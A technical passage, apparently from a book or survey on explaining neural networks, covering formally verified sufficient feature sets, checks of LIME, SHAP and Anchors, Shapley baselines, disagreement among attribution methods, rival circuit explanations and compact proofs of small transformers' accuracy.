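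In other networks the calculated range may be too wide. One of their examples has two inputs, x1 between 0 and 0.7 and x2 between 0.2 and 0.5. One middle neuron computes max(0, x1 + x2), which can reach 1.2, and another computes max(0, x1 − x2), which can reach 0.5. Adding these limits gives 1.7, but the first neuron reaches its limit only when x2 is 0.5 and the second only when x2 is 0.2, so the sum never exceeds 1.4. If the calculated ranges for two classes overlap, the overlap may not be real, and the program has to call the solver to check. Even then the ranges help, because a neuron that is certain to be always above 0, or always 0, no longer needs its own 0-or-1 variable.

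The largest speedup was on small, 64-feature pictures of digits. For a network with six layers of 12 neurons, explaining 180 inputs took 376 seconds instead of 3,505. On 20 MNIST pictures and a network with six layers of 8 neurons, the time fell from 9,171 seconds to 2,513, or about two minutes a picture. For many of the smallest networks, the extra calculations took more time than they saved. Both versions give the same minimal sets, whose sizes the paper doesn't report. The freed pixels may take any value, so these guarantees are much stronger than those for a narrow range, but the networks are tiny.

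### Merging neurons

Bassan and colleagues explain larger networks by replacing each with a smaller one. They merge neurons that behave alike and account for the resulting error, so the smaller network outputs a range for each class that is certain to contain the original's score. Any set of input features that is sufficient for the smaller network is also sufficient for the original. A set that is sufficient for the original may not be sufficient for the smaller network, because merging can make the ranges overlap.

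In one worked example, a network with three inputs gives (0,1,1) a score of 15 for class 1 and 46 for class 2. To test whether the third input alone guarantees class 2, we fix it at 1 and let the other two vary. After merging all three middle neurons, the scores lie between 4 and 28 for class 1 and between 17 and 59 for class 2. These ranges overlap, so they don't settle whether class 2 always wins. Merging only two of the neurons narrows the ranges to 8 to 22 and 37 to 55. Class 2 now wins in every case, so the third input alone is sufficient.

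The full method starts with a tenth of the neurons. When a set fails, it runs the original network on the counterexample. If the original's decision changes too, the feature has to stay fixed. If not, the method splits some of the merged neurons and tries again. It ends with the same minimal set as plain deletion, but cuts the average time per picture from 208 seconds to 122 on MNIST. On GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs in colour, the average fell from 23,504 seconds to 10,235, which is still almost three hours.

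The order in which the method tries the pixels also matters. On MNIST, the sets had 153 pixels on average when the method started with the pixels the output was least sensitive to, and 231 when it went through the picture in order. All these sets are minimal, so a minimal set isn't necessarily close in size to the smallest one, whose size is unknown for these networks.

### Freeing many pixels at once

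Deletion is slow partly because it goes one feature at a time. We can't test each feature separately and free all those that pass. For the applicant (1,1,1), savings and the guarantor each pass when everything else stays fixed, but the bank refuses the loan if the applicant has neither.

*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) gets around this by calculating how much freeing each feature could lower a bound on the score. The loan network's score is never below 8x1 + 4x2 + 4x3 − 10, because a ReLU's output is never less than its input. At (1,1,1) this bound is 6, which leaves a margin of 6 points. If freed features can take any value between 0 and 1, freeing savings can lower the bound by up to 4 points, the guarantor by up to 4, and income by up to 8. We can therefore free savings or the guarantor, but not both. If the values go down only to 0.8, the reductions are at most 0.8,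 0.8 and 1.6. These total 3.2, so we can free all three features in one step with 2.8 points to spare.

FAME computes linear bounds of this kind for every rival class. It then lets pixels vary, starting with those that could help a rival class least, and stops when the bounds would no longer guarantee the prediction. Next, it recomputes the bounds assuming that only a limited number of further pixels vary, which makes them tighter and often lets it free more pixels. Because the bounds are conservative, the pixels that stay fixed are always sufficient for the prediction, but they may include some that an exact solver could still remove.

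Boumazouza and colleagues compared FAME with VERIX+, an earlier method that relies on an exact solver. On a small convolutional network for traffic signs, FAME's sets had 322 pixels on average and took 7.4 seconds, while those of VERIX+ had 338 and took 185 seconds. On a fully connected network for the same signs, FAME was again faster, but its sets were larger (333 pixels against 313).

To measure the gap to a minimal set, they ran an exact solver on FAME's results. It removed about nine pixels on average for a convolutional MNIST network and less than one for a fully connected one. (They also report distances of 104 and 44 pixels for these networks. Those seem to be worst cases, counting every pixel that the faster steps had not shown to be necessary.)

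The hardest test was ResNet-2B, a network with five convolutional layers that classifies small colour photographs of animals and vehicles from the CIFAR-10 collection. Exact methods ran out of time or memory. A single round of FAME freed only about 5 of the 1,024 pixels. Repeated rounds freed an average of 476 in about 32 minutes on a powerful graphics processor, which still left more than half the picture in the sufficient set. The paper also reports an average of 241 freed pixels for the full procedure. The last step of that procedure can only free more pixels, so the two averages probably cover different pictures.

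| Method and network | Pictures | How far freed pixels can move | Pixels in the set | Time per picture | Gap to a minimal set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gomes and colleagues, 6 layers of 8 neurons | MNIST | anywhere | not reported | about 2 minutes | none |
| Bassan and colleagues, 7 layers of 200 neurons | MNIST | 0.01 | 153 of 784 | 95 seconds | none |
| The same, 2 convolutional and 3 other layers | CIFAR-10 | 0.001 | 308 of 1,024 if stopped at 1,000 seconds | 20 minutes to finish | none when finished |
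| The same, 2 convolutional and 2 other layers | GTSRB | 0.01 | 231 of 1,024 if stopped at 10,000 seconds | 2.8 hours to finish | none when finished |
| FAME, small convolutional network | MNIST | 0.05 | 122 of 784 | 6 seconds | about 9 pixels |
| FAME, small convolutional network | GTSRB | 0.01 | 322 of 1,024 | 7 seconds | none found |
| FAME, ResNet-2B | CIFAR-10 | about 0.008 | about 548 of 1,024 | 32 minutes | unknown |

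The largest network in the table is the one Bassan and colleagues used for CIFAR-10. It has about 4.2 million weights, going by the layer sizes they list, and nearly all are in a single layer. ResNet-2B has a more complicated structure, but its biggest layer has only about 100,000 weights. The largest language models that Golden rewrote in linear form are more than 10,000 times the size of either network.

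That CIFAR-10 network also has by far the narrowest range, 0.001. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as they usually do, an ordinary image file stores them in steps of about 0.004. The range then contains no other value the file could hold, so the proof doesn't cover any other ordinary picture. Bassan and colleagues chose such a narrow range because the network was "not very robust", meaning that tiny changes could alter its decisions.

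### Testing LIME, SHAP and Anchors against proofs

We can also use exact methods to check the faster ones. Anchors, which LIME's inventors published in 2018, is the easiest to check because it is meant to produce the same kind of result. It reports a set of features that should keep a prediction the same whatever values the other features take, but it only tests this on samples and doesn't prove it. We can check the set by using a solver to search for a counterexample.

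Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva began such checks on LIME and Anchors in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (2019). They concluded that these explanations are rarely correct over the whole range of inputs, and used the solver to repair the faulty ones and shorten the correct ones. In *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023), Marques-Silva reports that Anchors also fails checks on boosted trees, which combine many decision trees, and that LIME and SHAP do no better.

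*Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2022) later measured how often explanations from SHAP, Anchors and LIME were correct on several kinds of model, including simple neural networks. In most cases, more than 80% of SHAP's explanations were correct, as were more than 60% of those from Anchors and more than 40% of LIME's. The test raised these figures by ignoring counterexamples that known facts about the data rule out, such as combinations of features that never occur together. Most of the correct explanations also contained features that a solver could remove.

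Anchors did far worse on image networks. Bassan and colleagues ran it on 100 pictures from each of three collections, and its sets were sufficient for 25% of the MNIST pictures, 17% of the traffic signs and 3% of the CIFAR-10 pictures. Sets from SIS, another sampling method, were sufficient for 22%, 6% and 0%. Anchors was much faster, though, taking about a second or less per picture.

Even one rare counterexample counts as a failure, but Anchors rules are only meant to hold with high probability. A set that works for 99% of nearby pictures may well be good enough for someone who wants a rough idea of what matters, but not for a bank that tells an applicant that nothing else on the form could have changed the decision.

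The tests are less fair to LIME and SHAP, which give every feature a weight and don't claim that any set is sufficient. The tester has to decide how many of the top features count as the explanation. For the applicant (1,1,1), LIME's equal-weight surrogate gives income the largest weight and the other two features equal weights. Income alone fails the test, because the bank refuses (1,0,0), but the top two features together pass.

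### What a set of pixels is worth to a person

Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025) object in *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* that pixels are the wrong level for explanations meant for human readers. This seems right for the pictures above. A list of 153 pixels doesn't identify a stroke or a loop, or show how the network combines the pixels. The problem is less serious for loan applications or medical records, where each feature means something to the reader.

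Bassan and colleagues offer some evidence that their sufficient sets make sense to people. On traffic signs, 93% of the pixels in their sets lay on the sign, compared with 60% for Anchors. But a faithful explanation of a network that relies on the wrong features should look wrong to people. For the network that told cows from camels by the background, a correct sufficient set might be mostly grass.

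They also suggest that the red ring around one sign was not very important to the network, since they could free its pixels. But the proof shows only that the decision stays the same if the ring's pixels change by up to 0.01, which is too little for anyone to notice. If someone painted the ring blue, the network might well decide differently. With such narrow ranges, a sufficient set mainly explains why slight noise doesn't change the decision. That can be useful to an engineer, but it doesn't answer what most people mean when they ask why the network recognised the sign.

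To get away from pixels, Soria and colleagues look for sufficient sets among prototypes, the parts of training pictures that networks like those Rudin recommends use for comparison. Their example is a network that distinguishes emperor penguins from royal penguins by five prototypes. For one picture the similarity scores are 1 for an emperor's beak, 3 for its yellow neck patch, 1 for a black back and white belly, 8 for a royal penguin's beak and 2 for its yellow crest. The network computes

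emperor = 10·1 + 10·3 + 7·1 = 47

royal = 5·1 + 10·8 + 15·2 = 115

and chooses the royal penguin. The usual explanation for such a network lists only the best match, the royal beak. But if the first two scores had been 6 and 7, the emperor would have won by 137 to 115, with the royal beak still the best match. The usual explanation would have been the same for both pictures, although the network classifies them differently.

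We can find a sufficient set by deletion. Suppose each similarity score can range from 0 to 8. If we fix the scores for the emperor's beak at 1, its neck patch at 3 and the royal beak at 8, the royal penguin leads by at least 24 points whatever the other two scores are. If we let any of the three vary too, the emperor can win. The network therefore predicted a royal penguin because the image matched a royal beak strongly and an emperor's beak and neck patch only weakly. This explanation is exact and much easier to understand than a list of pixels.

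However, the proof is exact only from the similarity scores onward and does not explain the layers that compute them. Soria and colleagues named the prototypes to make the example easier to follow. In a real network, a person would have to guess from the training pictures what each prototype responds to.

### What would settle the matter for language models

Bassan and colleagues also tried their method on a small network that classifies medical sentences. The network comes from what they describe as the only language benchmark in the annual competition for verification programs. The method took 0.66 seconds and gave sets of about seven features. But the features were numbers that encode a sentence, not its words, so we can't tell from these sets which words mattered.

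For a language model, we would want to know which tokens in a prompt guarantee the next token, whatever replaces the others. We can do part of this by brute force. If the model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, we can prove that one particular token in the prompt doesn't affect the prediction by running the model 50,000 times, once with each possible replacement. Two tokens together would take 2.5 billion runs, and ten would take about 10^47, so for more than a few tokens we would need bounds or a solver.

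A convincing success would be a proof that a small share of the tokens in an ordinary prompt fixes the top next-token prediction of a model with billions of parameters, even when the other tokens vary freely over a stated list of alternatives. The alternatives would have to be real words, because a proof about tiny shifts in the numbers that encode the words would have the same weakness as the proofs about invisible changes to pixels.

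Failure would be easier to show and wouldn't require a solver. If replacing one token changes the output while the rest of the prompt stays fixed, that token belongs to every sufficient set. For a prompt of 100 tokens, testing every replacement for every token takes 5 million runs. If most tokens in typical prompts were necessary in this way, every sufficient set would contain most of the prompt, and a better solver couldn't help. The result would again depend on which replacements we allow. Far more tokens will be necessary if any word can become "not" than if each word can only be replaced by a synonym.

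## Whether there is one correct explanation of an output

The applicant (1,1,1) has two minimal sufficient sets, income with savings and income with the guarantor. Both are exact, so an output can have more than one exact explanation. Asking for the smallest set doesn't single one out, since both have two features. The two sets don't conflict, because both guarantees hold. Two exact explanations that contradicted each other would be more worrying, and critics have raised this worry about methods that divide a score among the input features and about attempts to find an algorithm in a network's inner workings.

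### Shapley values and their baselines

The best-known way to divide a score among features comes from game theory. In the 1950s Lloyd Shapley worked out how to share a group's winnings among its members according to what each one adds. For a network, the members are the features, and the winnings are the difference between the score for the input and the score for a baseline. We start at the baseline, switch the features one at a time to their values in the input, and record how much the score changes at each step. The changes depend on the order, so we go through every order:

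Shapley value of a feature = average, over all orders, of the change in score when we switch that feature.

Changing the inputs one at a time from the baseline (0,0,0) to the applicant (1,1,1), in the order income, savings, guarantor, gives scores of −2, 2 and 6 from a starting score of −2. Income adds nothing, and the other two add 4 points each. In the order savings, guarantor, income, the score stays at −2 until the last step, and income adds all 8 points. Over the six possible orders, income adds 0, 0, 4, 4, 8 and 8 points, an average of 4. Savings and the guarantor average 2 each.

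These values involve no estimation, but they change with the baseline.

| Baseline | Income | Savings | Guarantor | Question answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0,0) | 4 | 2 | 2 | Why does (1,1,1) score more than someone with nothing? |
| (1,0,0) | 0 | 4 | 4 | Why does (1,1,1) score more than someone with only income? |
| (0,1,1) | 8 | 0 | 0 | Why does (1,1,1) score more than someone with everything except income? |

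All three baselines score −2, so each row divides the same 8 points. The rows are compatible because each compares the applicant with a different baseline.

Much of the popularity of Shapley values comes from a theorem showing that no other division meets four conditions: the contributions add up to the whole difference, features that always contribute equally get equal shares, a feature that never changes the payoff gets nothing, and when two games are added together, each feature's share is the sum of its shares in the two games. But the theorem assumes the game is already defined, including the payoff when some features are absent. A network can't run with an input missing, so someone has to decide what to put in its place. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) makes this condition explicit by stating the theorem for a fixed "simplification function", which turns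 a list of present and absent features into a complete input.

Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) argue in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* that the uniqueness theorem is meaningless because researchers fill the gap in many ways and get very different results. They propose a version with a single baseline, as in the table, and a uniqueness theorem that properly applies to it, though the user still has to choose the baseline.

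### The comparison as part of the question

*The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) uses two imaginary hiring models to show how much an explanation depends on what replaces an absent feature. One model recommends every man who applies to a moving company, regardless of how well he lifts. Men make up 90% of the applicants, and all the good lifters are men. For a man who lifts well, the original definition of SHAP, which is based on Shapley values, gives 0.05 to being a man and 0.05 to lifting. The KernelSHAP variant gives 0.10 to being a man and 0 to lifting.

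SHAP replaces absent features with values typical of people who share the features that are present. If we know that an applicant lifts well, we know he is a man, so the expected recommendation rises from 0.9 to 1 even though the model never uses lifting. KernelSHAP takes the replacements from applicants in general, so knowing that an applicant lifts well doesn't change the expected recommendation. Both calculations are correct, but SHAP measures what we can infer about the output from a feature, and KernelSHAP measures the feature's effect on the output. An auditor checking whether the model discriminates needs KernelSHAP.

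Merrick and Taly also prove that when a method such as KernelSHAP compares an input with a group, each Shapley value is the average of the values found by comparing the input with each member separately. Comparing the applicant (1,1,1) with the five corner inputs that the bank refuses gives 4.8 for income and 1.6 each for savings and the guarantor. Comparing the applicant with the two other corners that it approves gives 0 for income and 2 each for savings and the guarantor. Income is therefore the main difference between this applicant and those the bank refuses, but it does not distinguish this applicant from the others it approves.

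Merrick and Taly advise choosing what to compare an input with before calculating anything. In their example, a model that predicts loan defaults rejected a borrower with a high income. When they compared the borrower with all applications, credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio each contributed about 0. When they compared the borrower with accepted applications only, these contributed 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03, out of a total difference of 0.23. The second comparison is closer to what a rejected borrower wants to know.

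An average can also hide large effects that cancel out. In another of their models, which predicts hourly bicycle rentals, the hour of the day contributed only about 3 rentals to a prediction of 210. But when the prediction was compared with individual reference inputs, the hour made the largest contribution more than 60% of the time.

We also have to say which output we are explaining. Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, report that the sign of a feature's contribution, and even which feature is most important, can change depending on whether we explain a model's probability, its log odds or its decision. In the loan network, where the score is the log odds, income accounts for 50% of the rise in the score between the baseline (0,0,0) and the applicant (1,1,1), 62% of the rise in the probability and 67% of the change in the decision, if refusal counts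 as 0 and approval as 1.

### Exact values that seem to mislead

A more serious objection is that exact Shapley values can mislead people even after they have settled on a baseline and an output. In *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023), Huang and Marques-Silva calculate the values for small models from truth tables, which list a model's output for every input. They compare the values with sufficient sets, which are sets of features that are enough to guarantee the model's decision. A feature that belongs to no minimal sufficient set is never needed to guarantee the decision, yet it may have a larger Shapley value than a feature that belongs to one. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that this can happen in functions with any number of features.

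We can build a case like this with two features, a and b, that are each 0 or 1. Suppose the output is 1 whenever a is 1. When a is 0, the output is 4 if b is 0, and 0 if b is 1. For the input (1,1), a alone guarantees the output of 1, so b is irrelevant in this sense. Now suppose we fix some features at 1 and average the output over all possible values of the rest. The average is 1.5 with neither feature fixed, 1 with only a fixed, 0.5 with only b fixed, and 1 with both fixed. Fixing a lowers the average by 0.5 if done first and raises it by 0.5 if done second, so the Shapley value of a is 0. The Shapley value of b is −0.5, so anyone who read Shapley values as measures of importance would conclude that only b matters.

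The loan network has a milder version of this. Having no income is enough to ensure that (0,1,1) is refused, but if we average the decision over the eight corners, savings and the guarantor each get a contribution of about 0.04 towards approval.

A defender of Shapley values can reply that they divide the difference between this output and the average output among the features, and aren't meant to show what guarantees a decision. If we know nothing about an applicant, the chance of approval at the corners is 37.5%, and learning that the applicant has the top value for savings raises it to 50%, so a small positive contribution is correct. This reply works, but it means we can't read the values as "importance", as people usually do. We could instead keep Shapley's formula and change the payoff, so that a group of features gets 1 if it guarantees the output and 0 if it doesn't. In the example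 with two inputs, a would then get 1 and b would get 0.

### Disagreement between methods in practice

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, studied how often popular methods explain the same prediction differently, and what people do when this happens. They first interviewed 25 data scientists, of whom 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction and 21 had often seen the results disagree. The interviewees cared about which features ranked highest, their order and their signs. All but one thought the numerical values could not be compared across methods.

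Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures. Four compare the top features in two explanations. They give the share of features that appear in both, the share that also have the same rank, the share that also have the same sign, and the share that match on both rank and sign. The other two measures compare how the explanations rank a chosen set of features. They applied all six to LIME, KernelSHAP and four methods based on the gradient, which is the slope of the output with respect to each feature.

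For a network that predicted COMPAS risk groups from seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of explanation methods gave negatively correlated feature rankings for at least some defendants. The study ran KernelSHAP on all 128 combinations of the seven features, so its sampling error did not cause the disagreement. On news articles, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words. On photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when they ranked patches of the image. Two gradient methods, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, had a rank correlation of 0.001 when they ranked single pixels.

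On tabular data, the gradient methods formed two pairs. Methods in the same pair agreed with each other but disagreed strongly with those in the other pair. One pair was the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over slightly altered copies of the input. The other was Gradient × Input, which multiplies each feature's gradient by its value, and Integrated Gradients, which adds up each feature's effect along a straight line from a baseline to the input.

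We can see why with the applicant (0.45, 1, 0.8), who scores 0.8. The slopes for income, savings and guarantor are 8, 4 and 4, so income comes first. Gradient × Input gives 3.6, 4 and 3.2, which puts savings first. Integrated Gradients with the baseline (0,0,0) gives 0.92, 1.24 and 0.64, which is the same order as Gradient × Input. All these numbers are exact. The slopes measure how much a little more of each feature would add to the score, while Integrated Gradients divides among the features the 2.8 points between this applicant and someone with nothing. In *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations*, Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues (2025) interpret the plain gradient as assuming that an explanation of the input exists in its own right, and Integrated Gradients as explaining an input only relative to a reference point.

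Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and engineers pairs of explanations of the same COMPAS prediction and asked which they would rely on if the two disagreed. KernelSHAP was the most popular method, at 67%, and Gradient × Input the least, at 7%. About a third of the participants' reasons concerned a method's theory or how recent it was, and another third concerned whether the explanation matched their intuition. Intuition would be a poor guide to a network like the one that told cows from camels by the background. The study also reports that 86% of people either use their own rules of thumb or don't know how to resolve such disagreements, but this figure is based on only 14 participants who said they had met the problem at work.

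### What contributions can't tell us

Contributions may also fail to answer the question someone uses them to answer. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves this for every method that is complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its contributions add up to the difference between the output and the baseline's average output. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's contribution depends only on that feature's function.

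Suppose a user sees only the contributions and wants to know whether raising a feature slightly would raise or lower the score. Any rule the user follows for answering has a lowest chance of being right among models where raising the feature raises the score, and another among models where raising it lowers the score. By the theorem, these two chances add up to at most 1, a total the user could also reach by tossing a coin.

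Two models that each have only one feature show why. Both give a score of 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input. In the first model, the score rises steadily between those points and keeps rising beyond the input. In the second, it rises to 1.5, falls to 1 at the input, and keeps falling. A complete method must give the feature a contribution of 1 in both models, because contributions have to add up to the change in score, even though raising the feature further would increase the score in the first model and lower it in the second.

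The theorem assumes that the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about, which it usually does. It also assumes that the range of possible models is wide enough to combine any behaviour near the input with linear pieces elsewhere. Moderately large ReLU networks meet this second condition, but linear models don't, and for them the contributions can be a reliable guide.

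The worst case may be rare among the networks people train, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested the methods on eight datasets, with ten networks for each. They changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked whether the effect could be predicted from the feature's contribution. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing at predicting which direction would raise the output and at identifying features that made a difference. Gradients and LIME sometimes did better on simple tabular data. On images, all the methods did about as well as guessing.

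The loan network shows how this could affect an applicant. Comparing (0,0,0) with the baseline (1,1,1) gives contributions of −4 for income and −2 each for savings and the guarantor. The applicant may conclude that they should raise their income, but even the highest income alone would leave the score at −2. The contributions correctly divide the 8-point difference, but they don't show what the applicant should change.

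Researchers make this mistake too. Bilodeau and colleagues quote a study of clinical trials that concluded from near-zero Shapley values that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the results. They recommend first stating the question, then running the model many times on altered inputs to answer it. For very small changes to a single feature, the gradient is enough.

### Rival algorithms in the same network

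Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out from a network's weights and activations what algorithm it carries out. It doesn't need a baseline, but that may not be enough to avoid these problems. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) examined in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* whether the field's usual tests pick out a single algorithm.

In the loan network, two formulas give the bank's decisions at the corners: "income and savings, or income and a guarantor" and "income, and either savings or a guarantor". They always give the same result but go through different intermediate steps. Only the first formula's steps match the neurons in the middle layer, since h1 is 1 when the applicant has income and savings, and h2 is 1 when they have income and a guarantor.

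To test such a match, researchers copy activations from one run of the network into another and check whether the output changes as the formula predicts. If the middle layer recorded "savings or a guarantor", copying its activations from the run on (0,1,1) into the run on (1,0,0) should produce an approval. But the second formula fails this test, because both neurons in that layer are 0 in both runs and the output is still a refusal after the copy.

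The tests were much less decisive in the networks that Méloux and colleagues trained. Their main example was a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, trained to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They searched for explanations in two ways.

First, they tested every circuit, meaning a part of the network that connects the inputs to the output, by removing the rest of the network. They found 85 circuits that still computed XOR without error. For each of these, they listed every way to describe its neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that was consistent with the activations. Each circuit had 536 such descriptions on average.

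They then worked in the other direction, starting with two formulas for XOR and looking for neurons that matched their intermediate steps. They found 159 matches that passed the copying test perfectly, including some for each formula. Altogether, the two searches produced more than 45,000 explanations.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the first kind of search and from 8 to 3,700 in the second. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number, but the effect levelled off after four functions. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, Méloux and colleagues searched only the last few layers and still found 3,209 working circuits.

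Many of these explanations may be compatible. If two circuits can each compute XOR alone, both are sufficient, and the network may be redundant. The explanations conflict only if someone claims that the full network depends on each circuit, which we can't test by removing the rest of the network.

Two descriptions of the same neuron can seem to contradict each other because the method has to reduce the neuron's output to fewer values. Suppose a neuron adds two yes-or-no inputs, so its output is 0, 1 or 2. If we count any output above 0 as "on", the neuron is an OR gate. If we count only 2 as "on", it is an AND gate. Both descriptions reduce three values to two. The statement that the neuron adds its inputs is exact and just as short, and it has no conflicting alternative of this kind.

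XOR also has only four possible inputs, to which Méloux and colleagues added slight noise, so it offers few chances to catch a wrong explanation. They accept that the problem might not arise in large language models trained on varied data, but think it is up to others to show why it would disappear. They argue that choosing the simplest explanation wouldn't settle the matter, because one extra neuron is a weak reason to reject an entirely different algorithm. They find it more promising to require that an explanation account for all the network's internal states, with a justification for anything left out.

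Researchers can choose different kinds of description. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that in the 1990s some researchers took networks that read a sentence word by word and described them as machines that move between a few states. Such a description and a circuit may both be correct for the same network.

### Whether agreement is evidence of truth

Schuster and Boge defend a careful version of the idea that we can trust a result when several explanation methods agree on it. They argue that for most networks we have no known correct explanation to compare a method's results with, so we have to look for consistency instead.

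Schuster and Boge propose two criteria. Explanatory robustness requires different methods with the same goal to give the same explanation of the same prediction, within some tolerance, and different explanations of different predictions. The second requirement is meant to catch methods that agree only because they always produce much the same result. Explanation method robustness applies to each method separately, and requires it to explain similar cases similarly and different cases differently. Some popular methods fail this criterion. Schuster and Boge cite a test of saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that supposedly matter most to a prediction. Many of the maps looked much the same for a trained network as for one with random weights.

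However, a correct explanation can fail the criterion for single methods. The applicants (0.49, 0.49, 0.49) and (0.51, 0.51, 0.51) have almost the same values, and their scores are −2 and −1.84. But the exact slopes are 0, 0 and 0 for the first and 8, 4 and 4 for the second, because the applicants lie in different linear regions. A method that reported these slopes correctly would seem unstable. Schuster and Boge allow the tolerance to depend on the context, but we would need to know about the boundary between the regions to choose a suitable tolerance.

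Methods can also mislead when they agree. For the applicant (1,1,1), LIME's equal-weight surrogate gives income, savings and guarantor the weights 4, 2 and 2. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients give the same numbers with the baseline (0,0,0). Income alone is worth nothing, but someone might take this agreement as strong evidence that it is worth 4 points. The methods agree because each one averages income's effect over cases where it matters and cases where it doesn't. Agreement is better evidence when the methods are likely to make different mistakes, but Han and colleagues proved that many popular methods all fit a weighted sum to the network.

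*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes treating disagreement between explanation methods as something developers can adjust during training. Training a network so that the methods agree might make it easier to explain correctly, but their agreement would then not be independent evidence that the explanations are right.

Schuster and Boge concede that consistency doesn't guarantee correctness, and that how closely the two are related still has to be measured. For many specific claims, we don't have to rely on consistency. For example, we can find out how much income contributes on its own by running the loan network on (1,0,0).

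### Different questions and rival answers

Two explanations compete only if they can't both be true once we specify what each leaves unstated, such as the baseline, the range of inputs or the output. The Shapley values for different baselines can all be true, and so can the slopes and the Integrated Gradients values. Bassan and colleagues distinguish which features are enough to guarantee a decision from which would reverse it if they changed, and answers to these two questions can also both be true. For the applicant (1,1,1), losing income alone would reverse the approval, and so would losing both savings and the guarantor.

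Some explanations do contradict each other. "Income alone is worth 4 points" and "income alone is worth nothing" can't both be true for the same baseline, and running the network shows that the first is false for (0,0,0). Two claims about which circuit a network depends on may also be incompatible, and the tests that Méloux and colleagues examined can't always distinguish between them.

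## How exact accounts of small networks have become

Several different explanations of a network's algorithm often pass tests that copy activations between runs or remove parts of the network. A stricter test is how much of the network's behaviour we can prove from an explanation of its algorithm. Researchers have tried this on networks so small that a computer can run them on every possible input, which lets us compare what they proved with the network's actual behaviour.

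### Finding the largest of four numbers

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each has one layer, which contains only attention, and each started training from a different random point. On average, they get 99.92% of the 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs right.

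The network's algorithm has two steps. It gives each number an attention score that depends almost entirely on the number's size, then copies the numbers to the output in proportion to the attention they receive. Raising a number by 1 raises its score by about 1.24. Since attention is proportional to e raised to that score, each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a number that is 1 smaller.

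The input 62, 62, 62, 63 is one of the hardest. The 63 gets about 53% of the attention and the three 62s share the other 47%. A number that gets all the attention scores about 22 points higher than the other possible answers, so here 63 scores only about 1.5 points higher than 62. For 10, 20, 30, 63, nearly all the attention goes to 63, so it leads by about 22 points.

The account leaves some things out, but they seem to matter little. Deleting the part of attention that depends on the order of the numbers barely changes the average accuracy. The copying step is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but this can cause mistakes only when all four numbers are that small, which happens in just over 0.01% of inputs.

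### Turning the account into a proof

"Attend to larger numbers and copy them" is only an approximate description of these networks. To get a proof from it, Gross and colleagues write a program that reads a network's weights and computes a lower bound on its accuracy. They prove that this bound holds whatever the weights are. The program can use the description to save computation, but it must assume the worst case for everything the description leaves unexplained. A bad description therefore gives a low bound, but still a valid one. The length of the proof is roughly the number of arithmetic operations the program performs, and a proof is compact if it is much shorter than checking every input.

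We can do the same with the loan network. Suppose we understand the neuron h1 but know only that h2 is a ReLU, so it can't be negative. An applicant's score is lowest when h2 is 0, which leaves 4·h1 − 2. This is above 0 whenever x1 + x2 is above 1.5, which is true of 12.5% of possible applicants, so we have proved that the bank approves at least that share. The true figure is 28%.

For each applicant in that 12.5%, we can derive the approval without error, even though we understand only half of the middle layer. An incomplete account can therefore explain a decision exactly when the margin is too large for the unexplained part to overturn it.

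### What a shorter proof costs

Gross and colleagues tried 102 kinds of proof on all 151 networks. These four show the pattern:

| What the program does | Operations | Accuracy it proves |
|---|---|---|
| Runs the network on every input | 2⁴⁷ (about 140 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Handles attention and copying separately, and checks only inputs with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ (about 34 million) | 95.31% |
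| Also treats all numbers well below the largest one alike | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 70.2% |
| Also avoids multiplying out the matrices that produce the attention scores | 2²¹ | 31.6% |

Running every input gives the exact accuracy but requires no understanding of the network and provides none.

The 95% proof relies on attention producing a weighted average. To certify the input 50, 20, 7, 31, the program checks simpler inputs that contain 50, end in 31 and use at most one other number from the original. If the network gets all of these right, it must also get the original input right. The proven accuracy is about 5 points below the network's actual accuracy, partly because the proof assumes the worst possible order of the numbers.

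The 70% proof saves more work by finding the worst case for several parts of the network separately. These worst cases may be unable to occur together, because they can require the same number to have two different values. A better way of adding them up raised the figure from 34.9% to 70.2% without any new claim about the algorithm, so a low figure can come from weak mathematics as well as from a poor account of the network.

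The account does matter, though. Among proofs of the same kind, the figure tended to be higher for networks whose attention scores came closer to depending only on size.

Compact proofs can also cover sets of inputs too large to check one by one. For networks that find the largest of 20 numbers, running every input would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, about 2⁷⁰ times the computation used to train GPT-3. The method behind the 95% proof took less than two minutes and proved an average accuracy of 88.4%. The method can therefore handle longer inputs, but these networks still had only one layer.

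The proofs are more useful as a test of the account than as a way to measure accuracy, because we could get a very good estimate of accuracy by running the network on 10,000 random inputs. The proofs also treat the weights and scores as exact real numbers, while computers round them. Gross and colleagues leave this small gap for later work.

### Small errors that compound

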